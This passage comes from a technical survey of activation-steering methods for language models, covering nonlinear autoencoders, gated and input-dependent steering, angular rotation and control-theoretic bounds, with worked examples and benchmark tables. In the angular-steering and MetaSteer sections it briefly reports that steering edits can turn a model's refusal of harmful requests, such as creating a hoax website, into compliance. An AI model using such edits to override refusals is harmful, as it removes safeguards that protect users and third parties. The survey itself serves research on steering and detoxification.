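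Computers store numbers with finite precision, so all activations are really discrete. Their probabilities could all be different, but the differences might be far too small to matter in training. If a bit U is 1 with probability 50.1%, the xor code is 1 with probability 50.1% in one class and 49.9% in the other. Detecting this difference reliably would take roughly a million samples. The exact theorem excludes the xor code, but a loss estimated from the paper's batches of 16,384 examples would barely penalise it.

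In practice, training may still find the right correspondence. In the simulation, U was Gaussian, so flipping the sign of a coordinate preserved its distribution and the extra assumption failed. Even so, when U and C were independent, the converted activations had an average squared error of 0.011, compared with 1.53 without conversion. One likely reason is that each simulated activation contained a plain copy of U, identical in every class, and a small network can learn to keep that copy more easily than to flip it in some classes. The right correspondence may be harder to learn from language-model activations.

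When the concept depended entirely on the first coordinate of U, the conversion error rose to 0.206. Yet a classifier for the concept classified every conversion as successful at every level of dependence. Such a classifier can't detect damage to anything else, so its results aren't enough to show that steering is exact.

Simai and colleagues therefore also checked whether their conversion preserved profession in the biographies. After they converted women's biographies to male, a classifier trained on the original BERT representations predicted professions with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 80.5% before conversion, so the conversion can't have changed the profession information much. But mean matching, the linear shift from Singh and colleagues, also scored 78.2%, and it did slightly better than the nonlinear autoencoder on DeepSeek and Llama.

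### Detoxifying text

Simai and colleagues also used the autoencoder to steer Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic text. At every generated token, they edited the final activation, just before the unembedding. They chose this position because attention layers after an edit can partly undo it by drawing on tokens the edit didn't change. The experiment therefore avoids the later layers that make behaviour hard to guarantee.

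Simply replacing each activation h with its conversion failed, producing text with a perplexity of 2,807, compared with 3.44 for the unedited model. (Perplexity is lower when the unedited model assigns the text a higher probability, which usually means the text is more fluent.) Reconstructing activations without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error.

They therefore used a modified edit,

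h + β[d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)],

where β sets the strength. As in Curveball, the original activation stays and the decoder supplies only a change to it. The table compares this edit with linear baselines at similar topicality, the similarity in meaning between prompt and continuation.

| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Mean matching, strength 1.5 | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 |
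| Fixed vector, strength 1 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| MiMiC, strength 0.5 | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Autoencoder, β = 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Fixed vector, strength 1.5 | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| MiMiC, strength 0.9 | 0.034 | 5.28 | 0.302 |
| Autoencoder, β = 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| Fixed vector, strength 2 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| MiMiC, strength 1.25 | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Autoencoder, β = 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

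The autoencoder matches or nearly matches MiMiC's toxicity and produces more fluent text, but its advantage at mild strengths is small. Each result comes from 1,000 prompts, and 232 of the unedited model's continuations changed when the researchers used a different type of GPU. They ran all the methods on the same GPU, but differences of a few thousandths in toxicity still mean little.

The erasure guarantee doesn't apply to the modified edit. Decoding every code as "non-toxic" would give activations that are independent of toxicity, because the code is independent of it. But the modified edit also adds back the original activation h, which reintroduces h's information about toxicity.

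The steering guarantee is also weaker, because the formula treats every activation as toxic. Suppose non-toxic activations are at ±1, toxic ones are at ±3, and the autoencoder is perfect. With β = 1, the toxic activation +3 becomes 3 + (1 − 3) = +1, as intended. But the non-toxic activation +1 becomes 1 + (1 − 3) = −1, so its sign flips even though it was already non-toxic. Using the correct label for each activation would avoid this, but would require detecting toxicity at every token.

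The researchers also tried plain replacement with a larger code of 2,048 numbers, which did produce usable text. Toxicity fell to 0.050 at a perplexity of 10.9. Plain replacement is the edit closest to the theorems, but it performed worse than the modified edit with β = 2, which had lower toxicity and lower perplexity.

Replacement didn't fully erase toxicity either. With the original code of 512 numbers, new classifiers could still predict it from the converted activations with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% before the edit. Chance was 50%, but the prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so an edit that lowered accuracy to chance would also have to remove much of the topic.

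## Fitting the strength, direction or angle to the input

The decoder that Simai and colleagues used to detoxify text fitted each change to the activation. Simpler methods start with an ordinary steering vector and use the activation to set how far to move, or to set the direction or angle as well. Cheng and colleagues' capped push is an early example of a strength that depends on the input.

### A fixed direction with a learned strength

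Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, change an activation h to

h + (c · h + c₀) d,

where d is a steering direction of length one, and c and c₀ are learned. They call the method CLAS. Ordinary steering with strength α is the case where c is zero and c₀ = α. Projecting out d is the case where c = −d and c₀ is zero.

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8), so the activations (2, 1) and (4, 7) have components of 2 and 8 along d. If c = −½d and c₀ = 5, the first activation gets a strength of 5 − ½·2 = 4 and the second gets 5 − ½·8 = 1. The activation that already had more of the concept therefore moves less, and the components after steering are 6 and 9.

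The strength is a weighted sum of the input's components plus a constant, so the edit is still linear, with A = I + dcᵀ and b = c₀d. The edit changes only the input's component along d. It is reversible unless c · d = −1, which is the case for projection.

Hsu and colleagues take d from a probe fitted to at most 200 labelled prompts. They then freeze the model and the directions, and fit c and c₀ at every layer to raise the probability the model assigns to the desired completions of ten prompts. The table gives average accuracy over 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and positive sentiment.

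| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe | fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| From a probe | CLAS | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random | fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| Random | CLAS | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

With directions from a probe, CLAS gains 34 points on step-by-step arithmetic and 22 on translation, but only 1.5 on sentiment. It does slightly worse than a fixed strength at producing ornate vocabulary. A fixed strength seems to be enough when the whole text should change in the same way.

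CLAS also did well against ReFT, a more expressive edit that learns the direction as well as the strength. Both methods learned from the same ten completions. On the ten tasks Hsu and colleagues used for this comparison, CLAS beat ReFT on the three larger models (86.3 to 76.8 on Qwen) and lost on the smallest (58.3 to 65.1). With so little data, fixing the direction in advance probably prevents some overfitting.

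A person can inspect the direction and the strength at each token. In one example, the model fills in two fields of a structured record. CLAS uses a single direction per layer to make the sentiment of one field more positive and the other more negative, which a fixed strength can't do.

The results with random directions are a reason not to read too much into d, though. On Qwen, CLAS with a random direction beat a fixed strength along the proper one. A random direction has no meaning, so most of the control there must come from the learned strengths and from how later layers respond. Venkatesh and Kurapath gave a similar warning about fixed vectors. Hsu and colleagues do have separate evidence for their probe directions, which detect the concepts with 93% to 97% accuracy on average, compared with 66% to 68% for random Gaussian directions.

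CLAS also differs from the fixed-strength baseline in ways other than adapting to the input. The baseline uses the same strength at every layer, chosen by trying several values, while CLAS fits each layer separately to example completions. Training only c₀, with c held at zero, would show how much of the gain remains when the strength doesn't depend on the input.

### A gate that turns steering on

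A strength computed from the input can also protect text that doesn't need steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, take any existing edit T and change h to

(1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h).

The gate g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. When T adds a vector αv to h, the gated result is h + g(h)αv. The edit is nonlinear because the gate applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to a weighted sum of the entries of h.

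The method, DSAS, fits each layer's gate by logistic regression on 32 sentences with the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral ones. It needs no example completions. On three models, the researchers chose the setting that reduced toxicity most while keeping perplexity within 5% of the original and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, within 3%.

| Toxic output (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
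|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Fixed vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

AlphaSteer learns an input-dependent transformation, and its parameter count grows with the square of the activation's dimension. A gated vector performed better with far fewer parameters.

The gate gives each token a value, and these values can be shown as colours over the text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried this while steering a model away from bananas. The gate was most active on the banana prompt and at tokens where the model might have mentioned bananas next. Given the opening of an unrelated story, the gated model continued the story, while the model steered with the ungated vector turned it into a question about programming. But one gated continuation of the banana prompt drifted into nonsense about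 a text file, so the edit was poor even though the gate applied it in the right place.

A linear gate also works only if a linear probe can detect the concept. In the earlier example with one class at ±1 and the other at ±3, logistic regression learns a slope of zero. The gate is then ½ everywhere, so every activation gets half the steering vector.

Gating can also lose information. Suppose activations below zero are toxic, the vector adds 4, and the gate switches sharply from 1 to 0 at zero. An activation of −1 moves to 3 and becomes indistinguishable from a harmless activation that was already there. A more gradual gate avoids this. A sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so the edit is reversible if the length of αv times the length of the gate's weight vector is below 4. This is the same condition that made Kim's residual blocks invertible.

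Hsu and colleagues ran DSAS, a nonlinear rule, on their 11 tasks with the same probe directions. It scored within three points of a fixed strength on every model, and CLAS, a linear rule, beat it by 8 to 19 points. The test was partly unfair to DSAS, because every prompt called for steering and DSAS is meant to skip prompts that don't. Still, each rule's training objective seems to have mattered more than whether the rule was linear.

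### Following the gradient of a classifier

Changing the direction for each input gives more freedom. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a small neural network to recognise six conversational tones or ten debating styles from an activation. Their method, K-Steering, changes h to

h − α∇L(h),

where L is the classifier's average score for the styles to avoid minus its average score for the styles to encourage. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which L increases fastest, so subtracting it lowers L.

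K-Steering's classifier uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide activation space into regions. Within each region, the classifier's scores are linear, so their gradient is constant. One step of K-Steering therefore adds one of many fixed vectors, depending on which units are active. With a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and K-Steering would add the same vector to every input.

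Suppose again that class 0 is at ±1 and class 1 at ±3. Two ReLU units can compute |x|, which works as a score for class 1. Its gradient is +1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. A step of 2 towards class 1 takes 1 to 3 and −1 to −3. But a step of 10 towards class 0 takes 3 to −7, which is further from class 0 than where it started. The gradient describes the score only near the starting point, and this score rises again once x passes zero.

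Large steps also failed in Oozeer and colleagues' experiments, where they quickly made the text incoherent and drove its score to zero. Repeating small steps and recomputing the gradient each time generally improved steering for up to ten steps.

With a single step at one layer, K-Steering raised the measured probability of one requested tone by 0.37, 0.17 and 0.46 on three models, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.24 for a difference-of-means vector. A second classifier, trained on the last layer, measured these probabilities. It has the same architecture as the classifier K-Steering uses, so it may favour that method. For the combinations where this second classifier measured the largest differences, a language-model judge picked the same winner in 10 of 15 cases. With three attributes at once, the judge picked ordinary vectors in three of five cases. When the researchers steered every layer,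 they found "no clear winner".

A person can inspect the gradient at any token and see which scores it is meant to raise. This explains the classifier better than it explains the language model, because the gradient may point along a feature that the classifier relies on but the language model's later layers ignore.

### Changing how tokens attend to each other

*MetaSteer* is at the edge of what counts as activation steering, because it changes weights. In each attention layer, four matrices compute queries, keys, values and outputs. The queries and keys determine how much one token draws on another. MetaSteer replaces each matrix W with

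W + λABᵀ,

where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters. It trains them once for each language model, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses for many concepts. The same A and B serve every concept, so the concept has to reach the model through its input.

Changing the queries and keys alters the attention score between two tokens by an amount that depends on both tokens. The added matrices are fixed, but their effect on an activation depends on the surrounding text.

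On AxBench, MetaSteer beat prompting on all six models. It scored 1.51 against 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.52 against 1.24 on Gemma-2-9B. These scores aren't comparable with those for FLAS, because prompting scored only about 0.75 on Gemma-2-2B in the FLAS evaluation. On a test of personality traits, MetaSteer scored higher than prompting on three models and lower on three, by at most 0.05 points. It also weakened refusals of harmful requests in some contexts.

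MetaSteer has no gate value or angle to inspect, so the researchers compared its average shift for each of 150 concepts with a difference-of-means vector. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as a different language or output format, and less well for changes to how an argument develops. Low agreement doesn't prove that a concept needs a nonlinear edit, as the researchers acknowledge, because a different fixed vector might match. The AxBench comparison doesn't settle this either. Showing what the dependence on context adds would require a comparison with a fixed vector trained on the same preference pairs.

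### Turning to an angle

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) change an activation's direction but keep its length. They reason that the direction carries most of the information, because many current models rescale each activation to a standard length before the attention and MLP layers.

They choose a plane spanned by two perpendicular directions of length one. The first, b₁, is a difference of means, for example between harmful and harmless requests. The second, b₂, captures how that difference varies across layers. Let p be the part of h in this plane and |p| its length. Turning to a target angle θ changes h to

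h − p + |p| (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂).

Turning *by* a fixed angle is linear, like the rotation that advances the weekdays. Turning *to* an angle isn't linear, because |p| isn't. The midpoint test shows the difference:

| Part in the plane | Turned by 90° | Turned to 0° |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (5, 0) |
| (3, −4) | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |
| Midpoint, (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Midpoint of the two results | (0, 3) | (5, 0) |

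Turning an activation by a given angle is reversible, but turning it to a given angle isn't, because activations whose components in the plane have the same length end up with the same component. Both edits leave everything outside the plane unchanged. Neither can move an activation further than 2|p|, where p is its component in the plane, so no choice of angle causes the kind of overshoot that a large steering strength α does.

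The method needs no training beyond finding the plane, and a single angle describes the edit, but learning what each angle does takes experiments. When Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to create a hoax website, it refused at 20°, complied at 200° and suggested a responsible alternative at 300°. All six models they tested mostly refused across one arc of angles and mostly complied across the opposite arc, although the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. A random plane had little or no effect on five of the six, which is good evidence that the choice of plane matters.

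Two models with three billion parameters often produced incoherent text across a wide range of rotation angles. Rotating only the activations that have a positive component along b₁ made the text much more stable. The edit then depends on the input in another way, because it skips some activations.

Vu and Nguyen describe vector addition and projection as special cases of rotation. With rescaling, this is true in the plane that contains both h and the steering direction, but that plane is different for each activation. In their fixed plane, rotation leaves an activation with p = 0 unchanged, while adding a vector would still move it.

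Discarding the original angle may also be too crude for some behaviours. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an average gain of only 2.2 percentage points from angular steering, which it attributes to sending every activation to the same angle regardless of input. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared six methods and found that, at the same target angle, those that let the activation's length grow modestly often preserved fluency better than those that kept it constant.

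### Combining a language with a behaviour

In the most useful head-to-head test, models must meet two requirements at once, such as answering in Arabic and being funny. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tested all 126 pairings of nine languages and 14 behaviours on nine models. The score is a harmonic mean of how well the answer meets each requirement and, for most tasks, how relevant it is.

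They adapted CLAS by adding one term for each attribute, so that h becomes

h + (c₁ · h + k₁) d₁ + (c₂ · h + k₂) d₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are learned constants. One version trains the two strengths separately. Another trains them together, on completions that show both attributes. They compared these with K-Steering and with *ORBIT* (2026), which extends angular steering to several attributes by turning each activation within a shared subspace, with gates for each token.

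| Method | Edit at each layer | Fitted to | All languages | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAS, trained jointly | linear | completions with both attributes | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| CLAS, second strength trained after the first | linear | completions with both attributes | 78.3 | 81.8 | 74.2 |
| Prompting | – | – | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| CLAS, trained separately | linear | completions with one attribute | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
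| Fixed vectors | linear | class averages, with tuned strengths | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| ORBIT | nonlinear | no training, only tuned settings | 48.2 | 77.9 | 22.4 |
| K-Steering | nonlinear | labels | 43.2 | 50.8 | 33.7 |

The two nonlinear methods rank last, and the best method is linear at every layer. ORBIT does well in English, where it beats prompting, but its performance drops sharply in Arabic. Joint training also preserved knowledge much better than adding two fixed vectors. On two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was 63.9% with joint training, 41.6% with the fixed vectors and 70.7% without steering.

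The steering methods fitted to completions with both attributes rank first, followed by the one fitted to completions with one attribute, then those that used no completions. Joint training alone adds 17.7 points to CLAS without changing the form of the edit. These results don't show that linear edits are better in general, because a nonlinear edit trained on the same completions might have done as well or better.

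Joint training also makes the strengths harder to interpret. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths for two attributes had the same sign at 71% of layers and tokens after separate training, but at only 39% after joint training. When the signs differ, one strength is negative, and that edit pushes away from an attribute the engineer asked for. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret this as the two edits adapting to each other. Reading a strength as "how much German this token needs" would therefore often be wrong.

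### What nonlinearity adds

As with FLAS, much of the gain credited to nonlinear steering seems to come from fitting the edit to the input and training it on the desired text. CLAS does both with a linear edit. But its comparisons with nonlinear methods change both the training data and the form of the edit, so we can't tell from them how much nonlinearity adds.

A cleaner experiment would take one direction d, one set of completions and one set of layers, and train three edits:

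1. h + c₀d, with a learned constant for each layer
2. h + (c · h + c₀)d, as in CLAS
3. h + s(h)d, where a small neural network computes the strength s(h)

Comparing the first two edits would show how much a linear dependence on the input adds, and comparing the last two would show how much nonlinearity adds. The third edit has more parameters, so the experiment would need enough completions to keep overfitting from hiding a real advantage.

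One could replace K-Steering's neural classifier with a quadratic one, whose score is a weighted sum of the entries of h and their pairwise products. This score's gradient is linear in h, so the edit is linear too, but its direction still changes with the input. In the example with classes at ±1 and ±3, the score x² has gradient 2x. A step with α = 1 takes x to 3x, which moves both points of class 0 onto class 1, as the ReLU classifier did. If a quadratic classifier did as well on real activations, K-Steering's advantage would come from the varying direction and not from nonlinearity.

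Angular steering already includes such a pair, since it can rotate an activation by a given angle or to a given angle in the same plane. Comparing the two requires a common scale of strength, because rotating by 90° moves every activation, while rotating to 90° barely moves those already near it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares rotation methods by their target angle, but rotating by an angle has no single target. Matching the average distance that each method moves activations would be fairer.

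## Bounds from control theory

An edit's effect on the text depends on how the remaining layers process the edited activation. The methods that fit an edit to its input handle this only through training or trial and error. Control theory studies systems in which each correction affects every later state. It can often bound how far such a system strays from its target, so it might supply the behaviour guarantees that most steering methods lack.

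### Layers as time steps

Write hₖ for the activation entering layer k and φₖ for the function that the layer computes. With steering, the next activation is

hₖ₊₁ = φₖ(hₖ) + uₖ,

where uₖ is the edit. In control theory, h is the state of the system, k is the time and u is the control input. Engineers speak of feedback when a rule computes u from the current state. CLAS, with its learned strengths, uses feedback, while a fixed steering vector doesn't.

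A controller that accounts for what a layer will do can often make smaller edits. Suppose an activation is a single number that must be at most 1 both before and after a layer, and the layer triples it. If the activation starts at 1, a controller that only reacts makes no edit before the layer, then has to subtract 2 from the output of 3. A controller that plans ahead subtracts 0.6 before the layer, leaving 0.4. The layer triples this to 1.2, and subtracting another 0.2 brings it down to 1. The squared edits add up to 4 for the first controller and 0.4 for the second.

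### The smallest step into an allowed region

Cheng and colleagues use a linear probe to define which activations are allowed. In the simplest notation, an activation h is allowed if its probe score w · h is at most a limit c. The allowed activations form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

To find the shortest step into the half-space, we can split any step into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The second part adds length without changing the score, so the shortest step has none of it and must equal −sw for some number s. This step lowers the score by s‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score has to fall by w · h − c, so the edited activation is

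h − (w · h − c) w / ‖w‖².

Suppose w = (3, 4), c = 5 and h = (2, 1). The score is 10, which is 5 too high, and ‖w‖² is 25. The step is therefore −(5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). This moves h to (1.4, 0.2), whose score is exactly 5. If the original score had been 5 or less, the method would have left h unchanged.

The probe turns the score into a probability of toxicity, 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)). Capping that probability at p means setting c = log(p/(1 − p)), which is −4.6 for p = 0.01. With this cap, the step in the example grows to (−1.75, −2.34), almost three times as long.

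"Shortest" refers to ordinary distance, which treats all directions as equally important. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* argues that this causes unintended changes to other features, and it weights changes by how large natural activations are in each direction. The weights can change the step a lot. In the example, if a squared change in the second coordinate counts four times as much as one in the first, the smallest step by this weighted measure becomes (−1.15, −0.38), which also brings the score to 5.

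Cheng and colleagues start with the harder problem of choosing the edits for all layers together, so that every activation is allowed and the sum of the squared edits is as small as possible. The standard solution works backwards from the last layer, but the layers are so nonlinear that it has no formula, and computing it would require gradients through the whole model for every token. They therefore find the shortest step for each layer separately. This loses the advantage of planning ahead, and the formula no longer depends on what the layers do. The limit still holds at every layer, because the method measures the activation that arrives there and corrects it.

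### What the limit guarantees

Cheng and colleagues describe their edit as "guaranteed (in probability)" to steer the output into the allowed region. Their theorem guarantees that the probe's estimate of toxicity for the edited activation is always within the limit p. Setting p to 0.01 therefore ensures that at least 99% of the text is non-toxic only if the probe remains accurate on steered activations.

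They tested this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They trained a probe for each layer on 30,000 online comments, then let the models continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings from the web. They used a separate classifier, trained on tweets, to evaluate the results. The main comparison used 25 to 37 continuations per model that were toxic without steering.

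The probes' scores stayed below p, as the theorem requires. According to the separate classifier, the share of toxic text also fell as p fell, but it stayed below p only for Mistral. With p = 0.01, the steered Llama did about as well by this measure as a version its developers had trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out comments | Correlation between probe and classifier on generated text |
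|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86.0% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.2% | 0.20 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 0.06 |

The model with the most accurate probe had the weakest correlation between probe scores and the toxicity of generated text, and that correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show that high accuracy on ordinary comments does not guarantee that a probe will track the toxicity of generated text. Cheng and colleagues also report that linear probes can detect negative text, but the generation experiments concern toxicity.

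The method added only 8% to 17% to the time per token. Raters who didn't know the source of the text still found it natural, but they were the paper's own authors.

### Barrier functions

The boundary of an allowed region can be curved. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state, positive or zero inside the allowed region and negative outside. For the half-space, B(h) = c − w · h. Control engineers use such functions to keep robots away from obstacles. If a controller makes B rise at every state, the system should end up in the allowed region and stay there.

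*ODESTEER* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to steering. Its barrier function, B, is the logarithm of the ratio of an activation's probability density among desirable examples to its density among undesirable ones, so B is zero where the densities are equal. Two common linear steering methods are special cases. If both sets of activations are Gaussian with identity covariance, B rises fastest along the difference of means. If B is estimated by logistic regression on the raw activations, it rises fastest along the probe's weight vector.

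ODESteer instead rescales each activation to length one, computes 8,000 random quadratic features and fits logistic regression to them. It then edits activations at one layer by taking ten Euler steps along a flow that moves at unit speed in the direction that increases B fastest. The total time T sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose desirable activations are at ±3, undesirable ones are at ±1, and B(x) = x² − 5. This example leaves out the rescaling, which would send 1 and 3 to the same point. An activation that starts at 1 moves right at speed 1 and reaches the boundary at √5 ≈ 2.24 at time 1.24. One that starts at −1 moves left and reaches the boundary at −2.24 at the same time.

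Zhao and colleagues prove that B rises along the flow at almost every point. The rate at which B rises is the dot product of its gradient and the velocity. Since the velocity is the gradient scaled to length one, this rate equals the gradient's length, which is positive unless the gradient is zero.

They then apply a simplified form of the standard theorem, which says that if B always rises, every path eventually enters the allowed region and stays. Three things can go wrong between this theorem and the edit:

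- B may have a low peak. Suppose it rises to −1 at some point and falls away on every side. Paths that climb to this point stop there, outside the allowed region, although B rises at every point around it. "Almost every point" doesn't exclude this.
- The flow may stop too early. With T = 1, the activation in the example only gets from 1 to 2, where B is still −1.
- An Euler step may overshoot. Zhao and colleagues use values of T between 4 and 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, so each step has a length of 0.4 to 0.6. If a peak is 0.1 away, such a step can land on lower ground beyond it.

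They followed 100 undesirable activations from TruthfulQA and found that B rose consistently. So these problems may be rare in practice.

Even a complete proof would cover only the differential equation and the learned function B. Time in ODESteer measures steering strength at one layer, not depth, so "staying in the region" means that stronger steering at that layer won't push the activation out again. The next layer still could, and the proof doesn't connect B to the generated text.

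The experiments are more informative, because they compare three edits that all use logistic regression on labelled activations. The first uses the activations as features, so its direction is fixed. The second takes one step with the quadratic features, and the third takes all ten steps. The table gives the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Unedited | Fixed direction | ODESteer, one step | ODESteer, ten steps |
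|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.0% | 34.7% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 46.4% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 54.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |

Most of the improvement over a fixed direction comes from the quadratic features, and nine further steps add less than two points. These edits use the same kind of labels and the same kind of classifier, so the comparison is better evidence for input-dependent directions than most of the earlier ones. It doesn't show whether nonlinearity is necessary, because the gradient of a quadratic score is linear in the activation and becomes nonlinear only through the rescaling.

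### Planning through the later layers

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) includes the later layers in the calculation. It uses the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a method from 1960 that finds the best feedback rule for a linear system.

Layers aren't linear, but a smooth function is roughly linear near any given point. Choose a reference activation h̄ₖ for each layer, and let δₖ = hₖ − h̄ₖ be the deviation from it. Let Aₖ be the layer's Jacobian at the reference, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For small deviations,

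δₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖδₖ + uₖ.

LQR minimises a weighted sum of the squared deviations and squared edits over all layers, where the engineer chooses the weights. The solution is uₖ = −Kₖδₖ, where the matrix Kₖ is called the gain. The gains come from a calculation that runs backwards from the last layer.

Suppose deviations are single numbers, each of two layers doubles them, and all the weights are 1. The calculation gives a gain of 1.5 for the first layer and 1 for the second. Without edits, a deviation of 1 grows to 2 and then 4. With the edits, it is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 after the first layer and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after the second. The first gain is larger because an early deviation has more layers in which to grow.

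The steering method, A-LQR, needs a target. At each layer, let vₖ be the difference of means scaled to length one, and μₖ its original length. The target for the activation's extent along vₖ is λμₖ, where λ sets the strength. The edit is

uₖ = (λμₖ − vₖ · hₖ) Kₖvₖ.

The bracket measures how far the activation falls short of the target. Kₖvₖ is a fixed direction for each layer, usually different from vₖ because it accounts for the effect of later layers. The size of the edit along this direction is a weighted sum of the entries of hₖ plus a constant, as in CLAS. The edit rule is therefore linear, although the system it controls is nonlinear. A person can inspect the shortfall at every layer, but the direction Kₖvₖ is harder to explain because it depends on a product of many Jacobians.

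### How close layers are to linear

Computing Jacobians for every token would be very slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, at the average activations of prompts with the desired behaviour, and reuse the gains for all inputs. This works well only if a layer's Jacobian is similar at other activations. A function whose Jacobian is the same everywhere is affine (linear plus a constant), so checking this similarity also tests how close the layer is to linear.

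One experiment compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. The score measured how much the Jacobians shared the directions in which they produce their largest outputs, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a complete match. For unrelated prompts, it was about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The scores were clearly higher than those for random matrices, and other models gave similar results.

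This is weaker evidence of linearity than it appears, because the score ignores which inputs lead to those outputs. Suppose one matrix turns (x, y) into (x, 0) and another turns it into (y, 0). Both produce outputs only along the first axis, with the same strength, so their score is 1. But the first matrix turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 0), while the second turns it into (0, 0). A controller designed for one matrix would make the wrong correction if the other applied. A more direct test would compare the matrices' outputs for typical deviations.

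For many steering methods, the approximation also matters most in the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, edited Llama-3.1-8B at layer 14 of 32.

### The bound on tracking error

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the steered activation can be from the reference at any layer k:

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k, 1)‖ ‖δ₁‖ + the sum over earlier layers i of ‖Φ(k, i+1)‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²).

It has four ingredients:

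- δ₁ is the deviation at the first layer.
- Φ(k, j) is the product of the matrices Aᵢ − Kᵢ from layer j up to layer k. It describes what remains of a deviation after the layers and the feedback have acted on it.
- εᵢ is a mismatch in the reference. Each reference activation is an average over prompts, and applying a layer to one average doesn't usually give the next average exactly.
- Lᵢ measures the layer's curvature, or how quickly its Jacobian changes away from the reference. It is zero for a linear layer.

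In the proof, each deviation equals the previous one multiplied by Aᵢ − Kᵢ, plus the linearisation error, minus the mismatch. Substituting this formula into itself layer by layer gives the sum. The bound assumes that the layers are smooth and the deviation stays in the region where Lᵢ is a valid measure of curvature.

Because the linearisation error grows with the square of the deviation, the bound can change abruptly from useful to useless. Suppose the layers and feedback together halve a deviation at each layer, there is no mismatch, and L = 0.2. A deviation of at most e at one layer is then at most ½e + 0.1e² at the next.

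| Initial deviation | Bound after one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 9.7 |

The bound shrinks with depth if it starts below 5 and grows if it starts above 5. Doubling the curvature halves this threshold. A mismatch of 0.2 at each layer lowers the threshold to 4.6 and keeps the bound from shrinking below 0.44. If the mismatch exceeds 0.625, the bound grows from any starting point. The bound is most likely to fail under strong steering, because the target is then far from the activations where Skifstad and colleagues computed the Jacobians.

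The theorem also assumes that the feedback corrects the whole deviation, while A-LQR corrects only the part along vₖ. Replacing Kₖ with Kₖvₖvₖᵀ repairs the proof, but deviations orthogonal to vₖ then pass through the layers uncorrected, so the new bound may grow where the original one shrinks.

A corollary bounds the distance from the target λμₖ, which is the quantity the engineer cares about. Its proof assumes that the reference activation is already at the target, which is generally true for at most one value of λ at each layer. In the first example with cheerful and gloomy texts, the cheerful mean (5, 6) extends 7.8 along the steering direction and the two means are 5 apart, so the assumption requires λ = 1.56. At λ = 2 the target is 10, and the corollary needs extra terms for the gap of 2.2 and for the constant push that the gap adds at each layer.

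Skifstad and colleagues checked the main bound in ten runs of Gemma-2-2B, and it held at every layer. They estimated each Lᵢ as the largest curvature in a sample of activations. An activation outside the sample could have a higher curvature, so the check supports the theorem's usefulness but does not guarantee that the bound will hold for new prompts.

### Results of A-LQR

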